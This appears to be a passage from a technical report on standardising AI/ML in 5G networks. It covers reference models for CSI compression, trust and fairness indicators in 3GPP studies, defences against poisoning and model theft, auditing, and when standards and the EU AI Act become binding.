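An ID also has to be unique within some area. In October 2025 the moderator proposed making it unique within one operator's network, and ten companies and institutes supported this. MediaTek wanted IDs that were unique worldwide, while Qualcomm wanted operators to decide. Even an ID that was unique only within one operator's network would become unique worldwide if combined with that operator's network code.

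Updates are more difficult. Suppose a network vendor adds samples to its dataset and retrains its decoder. If the new decoder can't decode what existing phones send, the dataset needs a new ID. If it can, the vendor could keep the old ID, add a version tag, or issue a new ID with a list of compatible older ones. Keeping the old ID is simplest, but it would not show whether an encoder was trained on the old or the enlarged dataset. A new ID without a compatibility list would make phones stop using compression even though their encoders still worked.

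### Choosing the reference model

Huang and colleagues propose choosing a reference in four steps. 3GPP would first agree on the simulations and input data, then on the type of neural network, and then on the training settings. Finally it would compare candidates on three criteria:

- **Performance** is the accuracy of the reconstructed precoders, or the resulting data speed.
- **Complexity** is the amount of calculation and storage the model needs.
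- **Robustness** is how well each half works with a partner of a different design that another company trained separately.

RAN4 has already made some of these choices. It adopted a transformer as the baseline and limited the phone's encoder to 500,000 parameters and eight million arithmetic operations. 3GPP's *WF on NR_AIML_air_Ph2* (2026), a draft agreement from May, gives the baseline encoder four transformer blocks. This encoder has about 278,000 parameters, according to the calculation attached to the draft.

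Companies still disagreed about the size of the decoder. According to 3GPP's *Ad-hoc minutes for NR_AIML_air_Ph2* (2026), Apple proposed making the decoder twice as wide as the encoder and reported that this raised the average SGCS by 1.8% without adding work for the phone. Ericsson, Samsung and the test-equipment maker Anritsu wanted the encoder and decoder to be the same size. Rohde & Schwarz, which also makes test equipment, wanted a decoder that would run on its existing 5G machines.

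These positions mostly match the companies' costs. Apple makes phones, and a larger decoder would burden the companies that make base stations and test equipment. But Huawei, a major maker of base stations, was also open to a larger decoder, so a company's products do not fully explain its position. Whichever design is chosen, companies with similar models and suitable chips will have less to redesign, whether or not they hold patents on it. A company whose best encoder works differently may have to accept lower accuracy or start again.

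The training data also shapes the result. RAN4 plans to use simulated channels for urban, suburban and rural areas, along with simpler simulations of single radio links. vivo wanted 75% of the data to come from the area simulations, to maintain performance in real networks, while Samsung proposed an even split. In the May draft, about 63% of the samples come from the area simulations. A reference trained on this mixture will favour designs that do well in 3GPP's simulations, which may not be the best designs for a particular city.

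Robustness was the least firmly established criterion in the process. RAN4 had agreed to consider it when setting the decoder's complexity, but the May draft still listed as an open issue whether to consider it when selecting the final parameters. Leaving it out would be a mistake, because a reference model is useful only if other companies' models work with it.

The reference will matter even to companies that prefer to exchange datasets. A laboratory needs a decoder to test a phone's encoder, and RAN4 has agreed that its test decoder will be the same as the reference decoder. A chip maker would therefore need an encoder that works with the reference decoder to pass, even if its phones normally used a different encoder.

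### Interoperability against flexibility

A fixed reference gives every company the same target, including small ones that could not negotiate an exchange with each network vendor. In the example with five chip makers and four network vendors, the nine companies would each train one model against the reference. With dataset exchange, each chip maker would have to learn four codes, plus a new one whenever a network vendor made an incompatible change.

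The drawback is that the code can change only when 3GPP changes the specification. Huang and colleagues warn that a standardised reference could delay new model designs and limit adaptation to local conditions, one of the main advantages of using AI. If a much better code appeared in April 2027, just after the planned Release 20 freeze, it would probably have to wait for Release 21, due to freeze in December 2028. Operators would then have to support phones with the old code for years.

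A chip maker can still build its encoder however it likes, as long as the encoder works with the reference decoder. But the results in TR 38.843 suggest that switching to a different kind of neural network would reduce accuracy somewhat, so companies would have a reason to stay close to the reference.

It is less clear how much performance models lose without local adaptation. At Murray Hill, the radio unit served a car park, yet models trained on indoor data had an average speed gain of 67%, against 62% for models trained on outdoor data. Korpi and colleagues attribute this to the outdoor training data having less noise than the test conditions. The result suggests that a varied general dataset may be nearly as good as local data, but it comes from one site with little movement.

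3GPP could reduce the conflict by specifying both a reference model and a way to exchange datasets. The reference model would give every phone a working default, and companies that wanted better performance could exchange datasets. In December 2025 the Chinese vendor CATT and two partners supported specifying all three options. Phones might have to store several encoders as a result, and a laboratory with only the reference decoder could not check how the other encoders performed with a network vendor's own decoder. Even so, specifying both seems the better compromise, because a reference model alone would tie improvements to 3GPP's timetable, and dataset exchange alone would favour companies with the resources to handle many exchanges.

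### Designs that need no matching pair

Some researchers avoid the problem by removing the trained encoder from the phone. In *Large and Small Model Collaboration for Air Interface* (2025), the phone multiplies its channel measurements by a fixed random matrix:

$$s = A\,\mathrm{vec}(H)$$

Here H is the channel, vec(H) is H written as one long list, A is the matrix, and s is the much shorter message. The base station uses A to calculate a rough estimate of the channel, and a neural network then refines it. The two companies only have to share A, so the network vendor can replace its neural network without involving the chip maker. But a random matrix isn't trained to preserve the most important features of the channel, so it generally needs a longer message than a well-trained encoder to reach the same accuracy.

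*Study on Downlink CSI compression* (2025) proposes principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for finding the main patterns in data. The phone calculates a new compression matrix for each report and sends the base station what it needs to reverse the compression. Neither side uses a trained model, so there are no models to match or to adapt to a new environment. But sending the matrix with every report uses some of the capacity that compression is supposed to save.

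Standards bodies could also standardise only a general type of model and limits on its complexity. Li and colleagues say this needs further investigation and that many vendors worry about disclosing proprietary information. Standardising the type would make the models easier to plan for, but two models of the same type can still learn different codes. Huang and colleagues would prefer specifications that guarantee compatibility between any two models that follow them, without a fixed reference. Nobody has yet shown how to write such specifications.

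### The work still to be done

The work item began in June 2025 and is due to run through 2027. 3GPP (2026) plans to freeze Release 20's machine-readable message formats in June 2027, three months after it freezes the release's functions. By December 2025, RAN4 had reported that a reference model and a standard encoder structure were both feasible, but companies still disagreed about which options to specify. Huawei preferred datasets, for example, while ZTE supported the reference model and parameter exchange.

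In May 2026 both directions were still under discussion, and RAN4 had not decided how many models it needed. Nine companies wanted a separate model for base stations with 64 or 128 antenna ports, while CATT proposed adapting the model for 16 and 32 ports. Companies also disagreed about how one encoder should produce messages of different lengths. Truncating a long message is simpler, but a separate output layer for each length raised SGCS for long messages by 3% to 10%, depending on the source of the results.

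RAN4 also had to decide how to publish a neural network in a telecom specification. The options included using ONNX, a common file format for such models, and writing out each calculation in 3GPP's own notation. The group had not decided whether to store the weights as 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, or whether test-equipment makers needed a more heavily rounded version so that different laboratories would get the same result.

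## Checking that a model is trustworthy and secure

The tests and monitoring covered so far mainly measure accuracy. An accurate model can still work badly for one group of users, produce predictions without explanations, or fail when someone tampers with its data. 3GPP's management group, SA5, studied all three problems in 2022 and 2023, but only a small part of that work reached its specifications.

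### From seven European requirements to three indicators

In August 2022 Nokia proposed that SA5 add indicators of trust to its study of AI management. The reason it gave, in 3GPP's *pCR 28.908 Add use case on AIML trustworthiness indicators* (2022), was that regulators might make such requirements mandatory. (A pCR is a proposed change to a draft.) Nokia cited the EU's proposed AI law and seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The seven come from ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019:

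- human oversight of the system
- technical robustness, including safety
- respect for privacy and sound handling of data
- transparency
- non-discrimination and fair treatment of different groups
- benefit to society and the environment
- accountability

Nokia turned three of these into indicators. Transparency became explainability, non-discrimination became fairness, and technical robustness became robustness. By April 2023 Intel and NEC had joined Nokia as authors, and 3GPP's *pCR 28.908 Evaluation for AI/ML trustworthiness* (2023) defines the three indicators. Explainability means that people can understand a model's predictions. Fairness means correcting and eliminating bias. Robustness means coping automatically with errors or corruption in a model and with changes in the underlying data, including drift.

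SA5's definition of explainability covers individual predictions but excludes the model's internal behaviour. This suits vendors because they can explain a forecast without revealing how the model works.

The other four requirements have no indicator. Accountability and human oversight depend on how a company is organised, so a model's score would be a poor measure of them. But the management specification also affects oversight, because it determines whether the operator can stop a model. ETSI's edition of TS 28.105 only recommends that the operator be able to activate and deactivate a model's predictions.

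SA5 published the results in TR 28.908, 3GPP's *Study on Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2024). The trust chapter lists 31 potential requirements: four on indicators in general, three on data, nine on training, six on live use and nine on testing. The proposed record, `modelTrustworthiness`, would have three fields, for the type of trust, the metric and the score. An operator might ask for "fairness, disparate impact, 0.8" when ordering a model, and the vendor would report the score the model achieved. The same record would serve for data, training, testing and live predictions.

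### What the indicators measure

TR 28.908 gives five numerical examples. The illustrations in the table are invented.

| Indicator | Type | What it measures | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Explainability | Whether performance changes as expected when inputs are added in order of importance | Accuracy rises from 60% to 75% to 80% as three inputs are added |
| Disparate impact | Fairness | The unprivileged group's rate of good outcomes, divided by the privileged group's | 60% / 80% = 0.75 |
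| Average odds difference | Fairness | The average gap between the groups in false alarms and correct detections | See below |
| Manhattan distance | Fairness | The average distance between samples from two datasets | Traffic records from two districts differ by 12 units on average |
| Missingness ratio | Robustness | The share of values missing from the training data | 200 of 10,000 values, or 2% |

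Some of these are weak measures of trust. The missingness ratio describes a dataset, and a model trained on complete data may still fail when an input disappears in the live network. Falsified data may also have no missing values. In 3GPP's *pCR 28.908 Add use case on AIML training trustworthiness* (2022), Nokia proposed three training requirements for technical robustness and three for adversarial robustness, which is resistance to deliberate attack. The final study has only three for robustness as a whole. It still mentions training and testing models on adversarial examples, but its only numerical indicator of robustness is the missingness ratio.

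The average odds difference can hide unfairness. Suppose a model warns of congestion so that the operator can add capacity. In wealthy districts it detects 90% of real congestion and gives a false alarm in 10% of quiet periods. In poor districts it detects 70% and gives a false alarm in 30%. The calculation is:

$$\frac{(30\% - 10\%) + (70\% - 90\%)}{2} = 0$$

The model is worse for poor districts in both respects, even though a score of zero is supposed to mean equal treatment. An operator would need to see the two gaps separately.

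SA5's study calls the proposed solutions promising but does not settle how its indicators relate to the data that networks collect, or how an operator and a vendor can interpret them in the same way. Without a shared interpretation, a vendor could report a fairness score of 0.9 and the operator would not know which groups the vendor had compared.

### Fairness for a model that allocates radio resources

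Fairness metrics mostly come from work on decisions about people, such as loans and job applications, where the good outcome and the groups are fairly easy to identify. A radio model usually has no information about a subscriber's income or ethnicity, but it can still affect groups unequally because of where they live, what phones they own and how far they are from a base station.

TR 28.908 contains one example from telecoms, in which an energy-saving model gives too little weight to user density. If density is higher in low-income areas, the model could switch off more cells there than it should. An operator could check for this by comparing shutdowns with public income statistics for each district, without knowing any subscriber's income.

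Users at the edge of a cell are a more common case. Their signals are weaker, so they need more of the base station's time to receive the same amount of data. Suppose a base station serves two phones. If each had all of the station's time, the phone near the centre would get 100 Mbit/s and the one at the edge would get 10 Mbit/s.

| Rule for sharing time | Centre user | Edge user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
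| Highest total speed | 100 Mbit/s | 0 | 100 Mbit/s |
| Equal time | 50 Mbit/s | 5 Mbit/s | 55 Mbit/s |
| Equal speed | 9.1 Mbit/s | 9.1 Mbit/s | 18.2 Mbit/s |

The first rule is hard to defend as fair, but either of the other two could be defended. Radio engineers often use a compromise called proportional fairness, which maximises the sum of the logarithms of users' speeds. In this example it gives both phones equal time. The operator still has to choose between the rules, because a fairness metric can't determine how much total speed the operator should give up to help the slowest users.

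Disparate impact becomes useful once the operator has chosen an acceptable outcome. The energy-saving application described earlier reduces a cell's antenna channels at night, which weakens its beams. The cell might have 1,000 users near the centre and 200 at the edge, and the operator might define an acceptable outcome as a speed of at least 10 Mbit/s.

| | Centre users with a good outcome | Edge users with a good outcome | All users | Disparate impact |
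|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 950 (95%) | 160 (80%) | 92.5% | 0.84 |
| With the model | 940 (94%) | 94 (47%) | 86.2% | 0.50 |

The average falls by about six percentage points, which an operator might accept in return for lower energy use. But nearly all the harm is to users at the edge, where the share with a good outcome drops by 33 points. A monitor that tracked only the average would not show this.

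The example also shows why a fixed pass mark would be a poor rule. The ratio is below 1 even without the model, because edge users have weaker signals under any method. Comparing the results with and without the model is more useful. The operator should also look at the rates themselves, since a model could achieve a ratio of 1 by lowering the centre users' rate to the edge users' 47%.

TR 28.908 suggests giving some training samples more weight, so a vendor could improve the result by making errors about edge users count for more. The operator could also set a minimum speed for edge users in the policy it sends to the controller. This limit is easier to enforce than a fairness score because the base station can measure speeds directly.

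### What reached the binding specification

TR 28.908 is a report, so its proposals are not binding, even though ETSI republished it as *5G; Study on Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ ML) management* (2024). The table compares its main proposals with the October 2025 edition of TS 28.105.

| Subject | Proposed in TR 28.908 | In TS 28.105 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a trustworthy model | Fields in the training request for trust scores in data and training | No such fields in the request |
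| Reporting trust after training | Fields in the training report for the scores achieved | No such fields in the report |
| Fairness | Metrics such as disparate impact, and training to reduce bias | An optional request for evenly distributed training data |
| Explanations | Requirements for training, testing and live use | One recommendation for live use, and an optional text field |
| Assessing trust | A separate assessment request and report | Ordinary testing, with detailed results in the vendor's own format |

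3GPP has since revised the specification. *Replace TS28105_AiMlNrm.yaml with the latest version in R19* (ruiyue, 2026) updated the specification's machine-readable file to version 19.5.0.

The closest item in the table to a fairness control is the request for evenly distributed data, which can cover areas, phones and types of network slice (a virtual network reserved for one kind of service). This would help if the vendor had trained the model mostly on city-centre traffic, but not much in the cell-edge example, where the model may predict edge users' needs accurately and still give them worse service because its objective rewards energy savings.

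SA5 could leave out the trust proposals without rejecting them, because the study documented about 52 use cases and recommended that Release 18 give priority to only a subset, chosen partly by whether a feasible solution was available. The study described the trust solutions as feasible and "straightforward" to implement. That was true of the record format, which needed only three more fields. The hard part was agreeing on what those fields should contain, which the study had left open.

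The omission is defensible as engineering because 3GPP requires every requirement on a product to be testable, and a laboratory cannot test a fairness score unless the specification defines the groups to compare and what counts as a good outcome. But SA5 could have defined a few narrow measures for particular uses, such as the share of edge users who stay above a minimum speed when the network saves energy. It instead treated trust as a general property of models, which made it much harder to agree on a common definition.

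The study also left the methods for achieving trust to vendors. This follows from the compromise over proprietary models. It is less of a problem than the missing definitions, because an operator that can measure a model's bias does not need to know how the vendor reduced it.

### Explanations that an operator may receive

Explainability came up again in Release 19. In 3GPP's *Rel-19 pCR TR 28.858 ML explainability* (October 2024), Nokia, Verizon, NTT DOCOMO and Deutsche Telekom proposed adding it to the next study, TR 28.858. Three of the four are operators, which have the most to gain from knowing why a vendor's model made a prediction.

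A draft of TR 28.858 from the same month, 3GPP's *Study on Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning (AI/ML) management Phase 2* (2024), distinguishes local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global explanations, which concern the model's general behavior. Its use cases cover only local explanations. An operator would use them, together with performance figures, to decide whether to turn a model off or return to an earlier version. They could be especially useful when several models are active and the operator must find which one is causing a problem.

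In November Nokia, NTT DOCOMO, Huawei and Verizon proposed a solution in 3GPP's *Rel-19 pCR TR 28.858 Add solution and evaluation for ML explainability* (2024). It had two parts:

1. A field called `localExplanationIndicator` in the training request. If the operator set it to TRUE, the vendor would have to train the model so that it could provide explanations.
2. A text field in the report on live predictions, to hold the explanation of each one.

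TS 28.105 includes something close to the second part, as a field called `inferenceExplanationInfo`. The training request has no field for the first part. An operator can therefore read an explanation if the vendor supplies one, but cannot use the standard request to ask for a model that provides explanations. It would have to put that requirement in the purchase contract.

The field holds free text, and its definition gives "critical features" in the data as an example of what to write. Suppose the load forecaster from the earlier example predicts low traffic on the night of a concert. If the explanation is "day of week, 60%; last week's traffic, 40%", an engineer could see that the model had not used the concert schedule and ask the vendor to add it. A bare forecast would not show this. But another vendor could comply equally well by writing "normal seasonal pattern", from which the engineer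 would learn nothing. Software could not easily compare the two explanations.

An explanation can also be wrong. Many methods generate explanations by approximating the model after it has made its prediction, so the stated reasons may not be the ones that led to the prediction. TR 28.908 proposed testing explanations for correctness, quality and robustness, but the prediction record in TS 28.105 has no field for the reliability of an explanation.

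An operator can partially check the explanation by changing an input identified as important and seeing whether the prediction changes. The operator needs a way to run the model on data of its choice, such as an emulator, so it again depends on what the vendor offers.

### Authenticating the participants in training

TR 28.858 also has a part called "ML authentication", which requires authenticating everyone who takes part in training, not checking that a model is genuine, as the name might suggest. The draft proposes to do this with certificates, tokens and mutual authentication, all of which 3GPP had already specified for its management services in TS 28.533. It concludes that the specifications need no further work. However, a proposed conclusion to the study, 3GPP's *pCR TR 28.858 add conclusion and recommendations* (2024), lists authentication among the capabilities to specify in Release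 19.

Reusing tested security methods is sensible, and authentication keeps unauthorized parties out of the training process. The draft also says authentication maintains the model's accuracy and reliability, but it cannot do that alone, because a genuine participant may have bad data or may have been compromised.

In federated learning, a valid certificate doesn't guarantee that a participant's updates are safe. Suppose 20 regional systems train a shared model, and an attacker has taken control of one. The server still accepts that system's updates because its certificate is valid. If the server gives all 20 systems equal weight, one-twentieth of each round's change comes from the attacker. TS 28.105 includes an optional minimum training score, set by the operator, for the interim model on each participant's system. The attacker could meet this minimum, since the score depends on data that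 the attacker controls. A better defence is for the server to test each update on its own trusted data.

The emulation part of TR 28.858 contains a more promising idea about trust. An operator would assign a model a level of trust and raise it as the model passed trials in more realistic environments. The model might start in a simulation, move to a digital copy of the network and then to a test network, and finally run on a few real cells at certain hours. At each level, the management system could restrict which settings the model may change, or block it from the live network. An operator could do this without seeing inside the model or agreeing on a universal trust score, but would need emulators that the model's vendor does not control.

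### Poisoned data, stolen models and malicious applications

Attackers can target a model's data, the model itself or the software around it. Poisoning means corrupting the training data so the model learns something false. Mobile networks are exposed to poisoning because they collect measurements from phones, which the operator does not control. TR 28.908 suggests adding noise to training data to ensure that it is free from poisoning. Noise may weaken an attack that depends on small, precise changes, but it cannot ensure this because it does not remove false measurements. Checking where data came from, and comparing phones' reports with the base station's own measurements, would address the problem more directly.

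An attacker can steal a model by copying its file or by collecting enough of its predictions to train an imitation. TR 28.908 suggests countering imitation by slightly altering the model's predictions to hide its exact confidence. This protects the vendor's property but has a drawback for the operator, because an auditor who relied on the altered figures would mismeasure the model's confidence. A vendor that uses this defence should give authorised auditors the unaltered output.

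3GPP's security group, SA3, writes the rules that protect exchanges between core-network functions. Under its main 5G security specification, TS 33.501, a function must present an access token when it requests a service from another function, such as delivery of a trained model from the NWDAF. This limits who can obtain a model through the standard interface, but it does not protect a copy that an authorised recipient already has.

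O-RAN has a larger problem with malicious applications because it allows other companies' software into the network. Its security group, Working Group 11, includes poisoned training data and altered models in its threat analysis. O-RAN's security requirements also call for suppliers to sign their application packages, so that an operator can detect changes made after signing. But a correctly signed rApp could still contain a model that its own supplier had trained on poisoned data, because a signature identifies the supplier without verifying what the application will do. The permission checks on R1 can limit the damage by restricting the data the rApp can read and the settings it can change.

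### ETSI's security baseline

ETSI's general requirements for AI security began outside telecoms, with a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI that the UK government published in January 2025. ETSI's committee on Securing AI used the code as the basis for a technical specification, TS 104 223, and then for a European Standard, EN 304 223. Both documents apply to AI systems in general and do not depend on 3GPP's interfaces.

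The baseline has 13 principles, arranged by stage of life:

| Stage | Principles | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 | Staff awareness, secure design, risk assessment, human responsibility |
| Development | 5 | Protecting assets and infrastructure, supply chains, documentation, testing |
| Deployment | 1 | Informing users and others affected |
| Maintenance | 2 | Security updates, monitoring |
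| End of life | 1 | Disposing of data and models |

Each principle contains more specific provisions, addressed to particular parties such as developers and system operators. Three of them would fill gaps in the telecom specifications:

- Developers must publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they release to others. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. An operator could use it to confirm that the model it loaded is the one the vendor released.
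- Developers who use public training data must document where they obtained it and how they used it in the model. If somebody later discovers that a dataset was poisoned, the developer can find the affected models.
- System operators must log system and user actions, to support investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities.

These suit an audit better than a general trust score does, because an auditor can check whether a hash matches or a log exists. The auditor learns less from them about how the model behaves, since a model with the right hash, documented data and a complete log could still halve the number of edge users with adequate service. The hash would also change every time the vendor retrained the model, so an operator would need a new hash and probably a new security test.

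Frequent retraining is a problem for a one-time audit. ETSI's TS 104 008 describes continuous auditing, in which the assessor turns requirements into measurable quantities and collects evidence repeatedly while the system is in use. Mobile networks are well suited to this because they already produce performance figures continuously. An operator could, for example, recalculate the disparate impact for edge users every week and after each new model version, and order a full review if it fell below an agreed level. Someone would still have to choose the measure and the level, because 3GPP has not done so.

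### What an auditor could verify

TS 28.105 would give an auditor more evidence about the effects of a vendor's model than about how the vendor made it. For models in live use, the specification requires that an authorised party be able to obtain the model's outputs, an evaluation of its performance, and information about the actions that followed from its outputs. It only recommends access to a history of predictions and the conditions in which the model made them.

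Suppose a regulator asks whether the energy-saving model harms users at the cell edge. The auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Have the operator run the model on alternate nights for two months, with the conventional method on the other nights.
2. Use the model's outputs and the record of actions to confirm when it reduced the antenna channels.
3. Collect users' speeds and signal strengths from the base stations, and use signal strength to separate edge users from the rest.
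4. Compare the share of edge users above the minimum speed on the two sets of nights.

The vendor would not have to reveal the algorithm, and most of the evidence would come from measurements of the network. If another company made the base stations, the auditor would not depend on the model's vendor for the speed data either. The main obstacle is that the first step requires the operator to be able to switch the model off, which TS 28.105 only recommends.

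Other claims are harder to check:

| Vendor's claim | What an auditor can check | What rests on the vendor's word |
|---|---|---|
| "This is the model we tested" | The hash, if the vendor supplies one | That the vendor tested the file with that hash |
| "We trained it on representative data" | Which of the operator's files the vendor used | What other data the vendor added or discarded |
| "The explanations are accurate" | Whether predictions respond to the inputs named, if an emulator is available | How the vendor produced the explanations |
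| "It resists attack" | Results of independent tests, if the contract allows them | Resistance to attacks nobody tested |
| "It treats users fairly" | Outcomes for groups the operator can identify | Whether the vendor trained it with fairness in mind |

Operators rely least on the vendor's word when checking fairness, although fairness was the vaguest of SA5's three indicators. They can see users' speeds in the network, so they can define an acceptable outcome and measure it themselves. They rely most on the vendor's word for training data, because none of the many fields 3GPP specified for it lets an outsider reconstruct what the model learned from. An operator that needs to verify the training data needs a contractual right to inspect the vendor's records, or to have an independent laboratory inspect them under a confidentiality agreement.

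## Making a voluntary specification binding

3GPP, the O-RAN ALLIANCE and ETSI cannot enforce their specifications the way a court can enforce a contractual right of inspection. They cannot fine a vendor, recall a product or order an operator to switch on a feature. Companies still follow much of what these bodies publish, mainly because incompatible equipment fails, operators write specifications into contracts, certification schemes test for them, laws refer to them, and trade rules favour them. These pressures affect some of the AI rules much more than others.

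### How the documents come to bind

If a phone formats its channel reports wrongly, the base station cannot read them, and the phone's maker will probably find out on the first day of testing. This kind of enforcement needs no authority, but it works only for the parts of a specification that other equipment relies on. For example, a training product can omit the validation score from its report and still connect just as well.

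Operators can make the other specifications binding through purchase contracts. An operator can list specifications in its call for bids and have each bidder state, clause by clause, whether its product complies. It can also turn a recommendation into an obligation. For example, it could require the validation score and the number of samples used to calculate it, and hold back part of the price until the vendor supplies both.

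This depends on bargaining power, since a very large operator can insist on such terms but a small one often has to accept the product as it is. Long lists of options make the problem worse, since the operator has to negotiate and test each one. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *Multiple operators are getting their hands dirty deploying O-RAN based networks* reports that operators want fewer options and clear guidance on what works in practice. A contract also gives rights only to the companies that sign it, so subscribers at the edge of a cell cannot use it to complain about an energy-saving model.

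For phones, the main certification schemes are the Global Certification Forum and, in North America, PTCRB. Both are voluntary, but many operators will not sell an uncertified phone. The schemes rely largely on 3GPP's conformance tests, so a requirement without a 3GPP test has little effect on certification. Laboratories test an optional feature only if the phone's maker declares support for it. Once the tests are ready, a phone that predicts beams badly can fail certification, but a phone that does not offer beam prediction can still pass.

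The GSMA's security scheme for network equipment, NESAS, uses tests written by 3GPP. The 3GPP tests for the NWDAF, TS 33.521, check whether the function resists attack but don't assess the quality of its predictions.

*Standards for Global Markets* (2010) explains that compliance with a standard is not mandatory until governments build it into law. The EU has done this for phones through its Radio Equipment Directive, which requires radio equipment to use the spectrum efficiently and avoid harmful interference. ETSI writes harmonised standards that turn this general duty into measurable limits, many of which come from 3GPP's specifications. This can give legal weight to a limit that engineers agreed at a 3GPP meeting. 3GPP's rules for managing AI models have not yet gained legal weight in this way.

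Trade law exerts weaker pressure. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. In 2004 China indefinitely postponed a plan to make its own Wi-Fi security standard compulsory, after the United States objected to the plan as a trade barrier.

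The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count as international. There is a good case that 3GPP's radio specifications count, because the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, includes them in its recommendation on 5G radio interfaces. The case is weaker for TS 28.105, which deals with the management system. A regulation that follows an international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A regulation requiring fairness scores for network models would not have that protection, because no telecom standard defines such scores.

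### Connecting products and limiting harm

*International "Standards" and International Governance*, a 2001 paper by the political scientists Abbott and Snidal, distinguishes two problems that standards address. The first is network externalities, where a product becomes more useful as more people use compatible products. The second is the kind of externality associated with the economist Arthur Pigou, where one party's actions harm others who have no say in them, with pollution as the usual example.

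Companies have different incentives in the two cases. Suppose two vendors must each choose a message format. Each earns 10 if they choose the same one, because their products then work together, and nothing otherwise. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The vendors may argue about which format to use, as companies have over the reference model for CSI compression, but once they have agreed, neither gains by switching to another.

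Suppose the vendors are deciding whether to publish honest validation scores. Publishing costs a vendor 2. Each vendor that publishes also makes buyers trust AI products more, which is worth 1.5 to every vendor, including itself.

| | Vendor B publishes | Vendor B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A publishes | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 0.5, B gains 1.5 |
| Vendor A does not | A gains 1.5, B loses 0.5 | Both get 0 |

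Whatever B does, A is better off by 0.5 if it does not publish, and the same is true for B. So neither publishes and both get nothing, although each would have gained 1 if both had published. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and vendors usually need outside pressure, such as a law or a demanding customer, to escape it.

Abbott and Snidal also distinguish physical or technological externalities from those that arise when governments make policy. A vendor that sells across Europe would face the second kind if each country set its own rules for network models. Avoiding this is one reason for having a single EU law.

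### Does the distinction predict which rules became mandatory?

If companies readily adopt standards for connecting products but resist standards for limiting harm, the connection standards should have become requirements more often. The table sorts fourteen of the AI rules described earlier by their main purpose.

| Rule | Main purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Standard form for ordering training | Connecting | Required |
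| Registering and deploying models over R1 | Connecting | Required |
| Federated learning | Connecting | Recommended |
| Associated ID for beam models | Connecting | Optional |
| Reporting a model's performance over R1 | Limiting harm | Required |
| Performance thresholds set by the operator | Limiting harm | Required |
| Access to a live model's outputs and evaluation | Limiting harm | Required |
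| Minimum performance for a phone's CSI predictions | Limiting harm | Requirement planned |
| Validation score in the training report | Limiting harm | Optional |
| Operator's ability to deactivate predictions | Limiting harm | Recommended |
| Turning off a function the phone reports as unsuitable | Limiting harm | Recommended |
| Minimum score for keeping a live model on | Limiting harm | None |
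| Explanations of predictions | Limiting harm | Optional |
| Fairness metrics | Limiting harm | None |

The simple prediction is right for two of the four connecting rules and six of the ten harm-limiting rules, or eight of fourteen in total. Guessing that none of the rules would be mandatory would also have been right eight times. The sorting of rules into these two groups is also debatable, because a performance report both connects two products and helps limit harm.

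The two connecting rules that don't fit the theory's prediction are weak evidence against it, because Abbott and Snidal's distinction is about why companies cooperate, not whether a specification contains the word "shall". A base station does not have to send an associated ID, but any ID it does send must be in the standard format for phones to read it.

The four harm-limiting rules that became requirements, or are about to, protect companies that buy the product or have to connect to it. An operator loses money if a live model fails, and a phone with bad channel predictions makes a network vendor's base station perform worse. These companies send engineers to the meetings, but the groups of subscribers that the fairness metrics would mainly have protected do not.

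However, operators' representation in the standards bodies does not guarantee that they get every protection. Validation scores and the ability to deactivate predictions also protect operators, but neither became mandatory. The clearest pattern is that the bodies have been more willing to require information about a live model than action based on it.

Fallback is a special case because an interoperability rule provides much of the protection. Base stations must still serve older phones that have no AI features, so they need to keep the conventional methods that fallback depends on. If a future network function were designed without a conventional method, 3GPP would have to require one specifically for fallback.

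### When the EU would treat a network model as high-risk

The EU's AI Act is the most likely source of outside pressure in Europe. It requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to meet requirements for risk management, sound training data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security. One high-risk category is AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure.

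The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, set two conditions for this category. The system must be a safety component, and the organisation using it must be one that a member state has identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on protecting essential services. Member states had until July 2026 to identify these organisations, which can include providers of public mobile networks.

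The first condition excludes most models in a mobile network. The draft limits safety components to systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, and so prevent injury or damage to property. It excludes systems that only improve performance, efficiency or cost, and gives network load prediction as an example. It also excludes systems used solely for cybersecurity. The table applies the draft to some typical cases.

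| AI system | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Load forecaster | Not high-risk | The draft excludes it by name |
| Beam or CSI model in a base station | Not high-risk | It improves performance |
| Model that detects intruders in the core network | Not high-risk | It serves only cybersecurity |
| Fire-alarm control in a critical operator's data centre | High-risk | It directly protects people and the building |
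| Energy-saving model that can shut down the only cell in an area | Unclear | Its failure could block emergency calls |

The last case is hard because the law changed after the draft appeared. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July. Under the new Article 6(1a), AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or service efficiency is not a safety component. But Article 6(1b) makes an exception for any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety".

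A vendor could argue that its energy-saving model only optimises performance, and a regulator could reply that people are in danger if they cannot call an ambulance. The draft guidelines support the vendor's argument, since they focus on physical infrastructure and place a similar system for optimising road traffic outside the category, even though that system may affect the availability of services. Under the guidelines, assessors should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. An operator would therefore have a good case if it always kept one cell on in each area, under a limit the model cannot override. Without such a limit, Article 6(1b) seems to apply fairly directly.

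The European Commission's guidelines will not be binding even when they are final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, according to the general part of the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation closed on 23 July, one day before the Digital Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal, and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year.

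Classification depends mainly on the purpose the provider declares, so a vendor has some control over it. But a vendor cannot avoid a high-risk classification by splitting one system into parts, because the draft treats AI systems that work together for a high-risk purpose as a single system. This could cover an rApp and an xApp from different companies.

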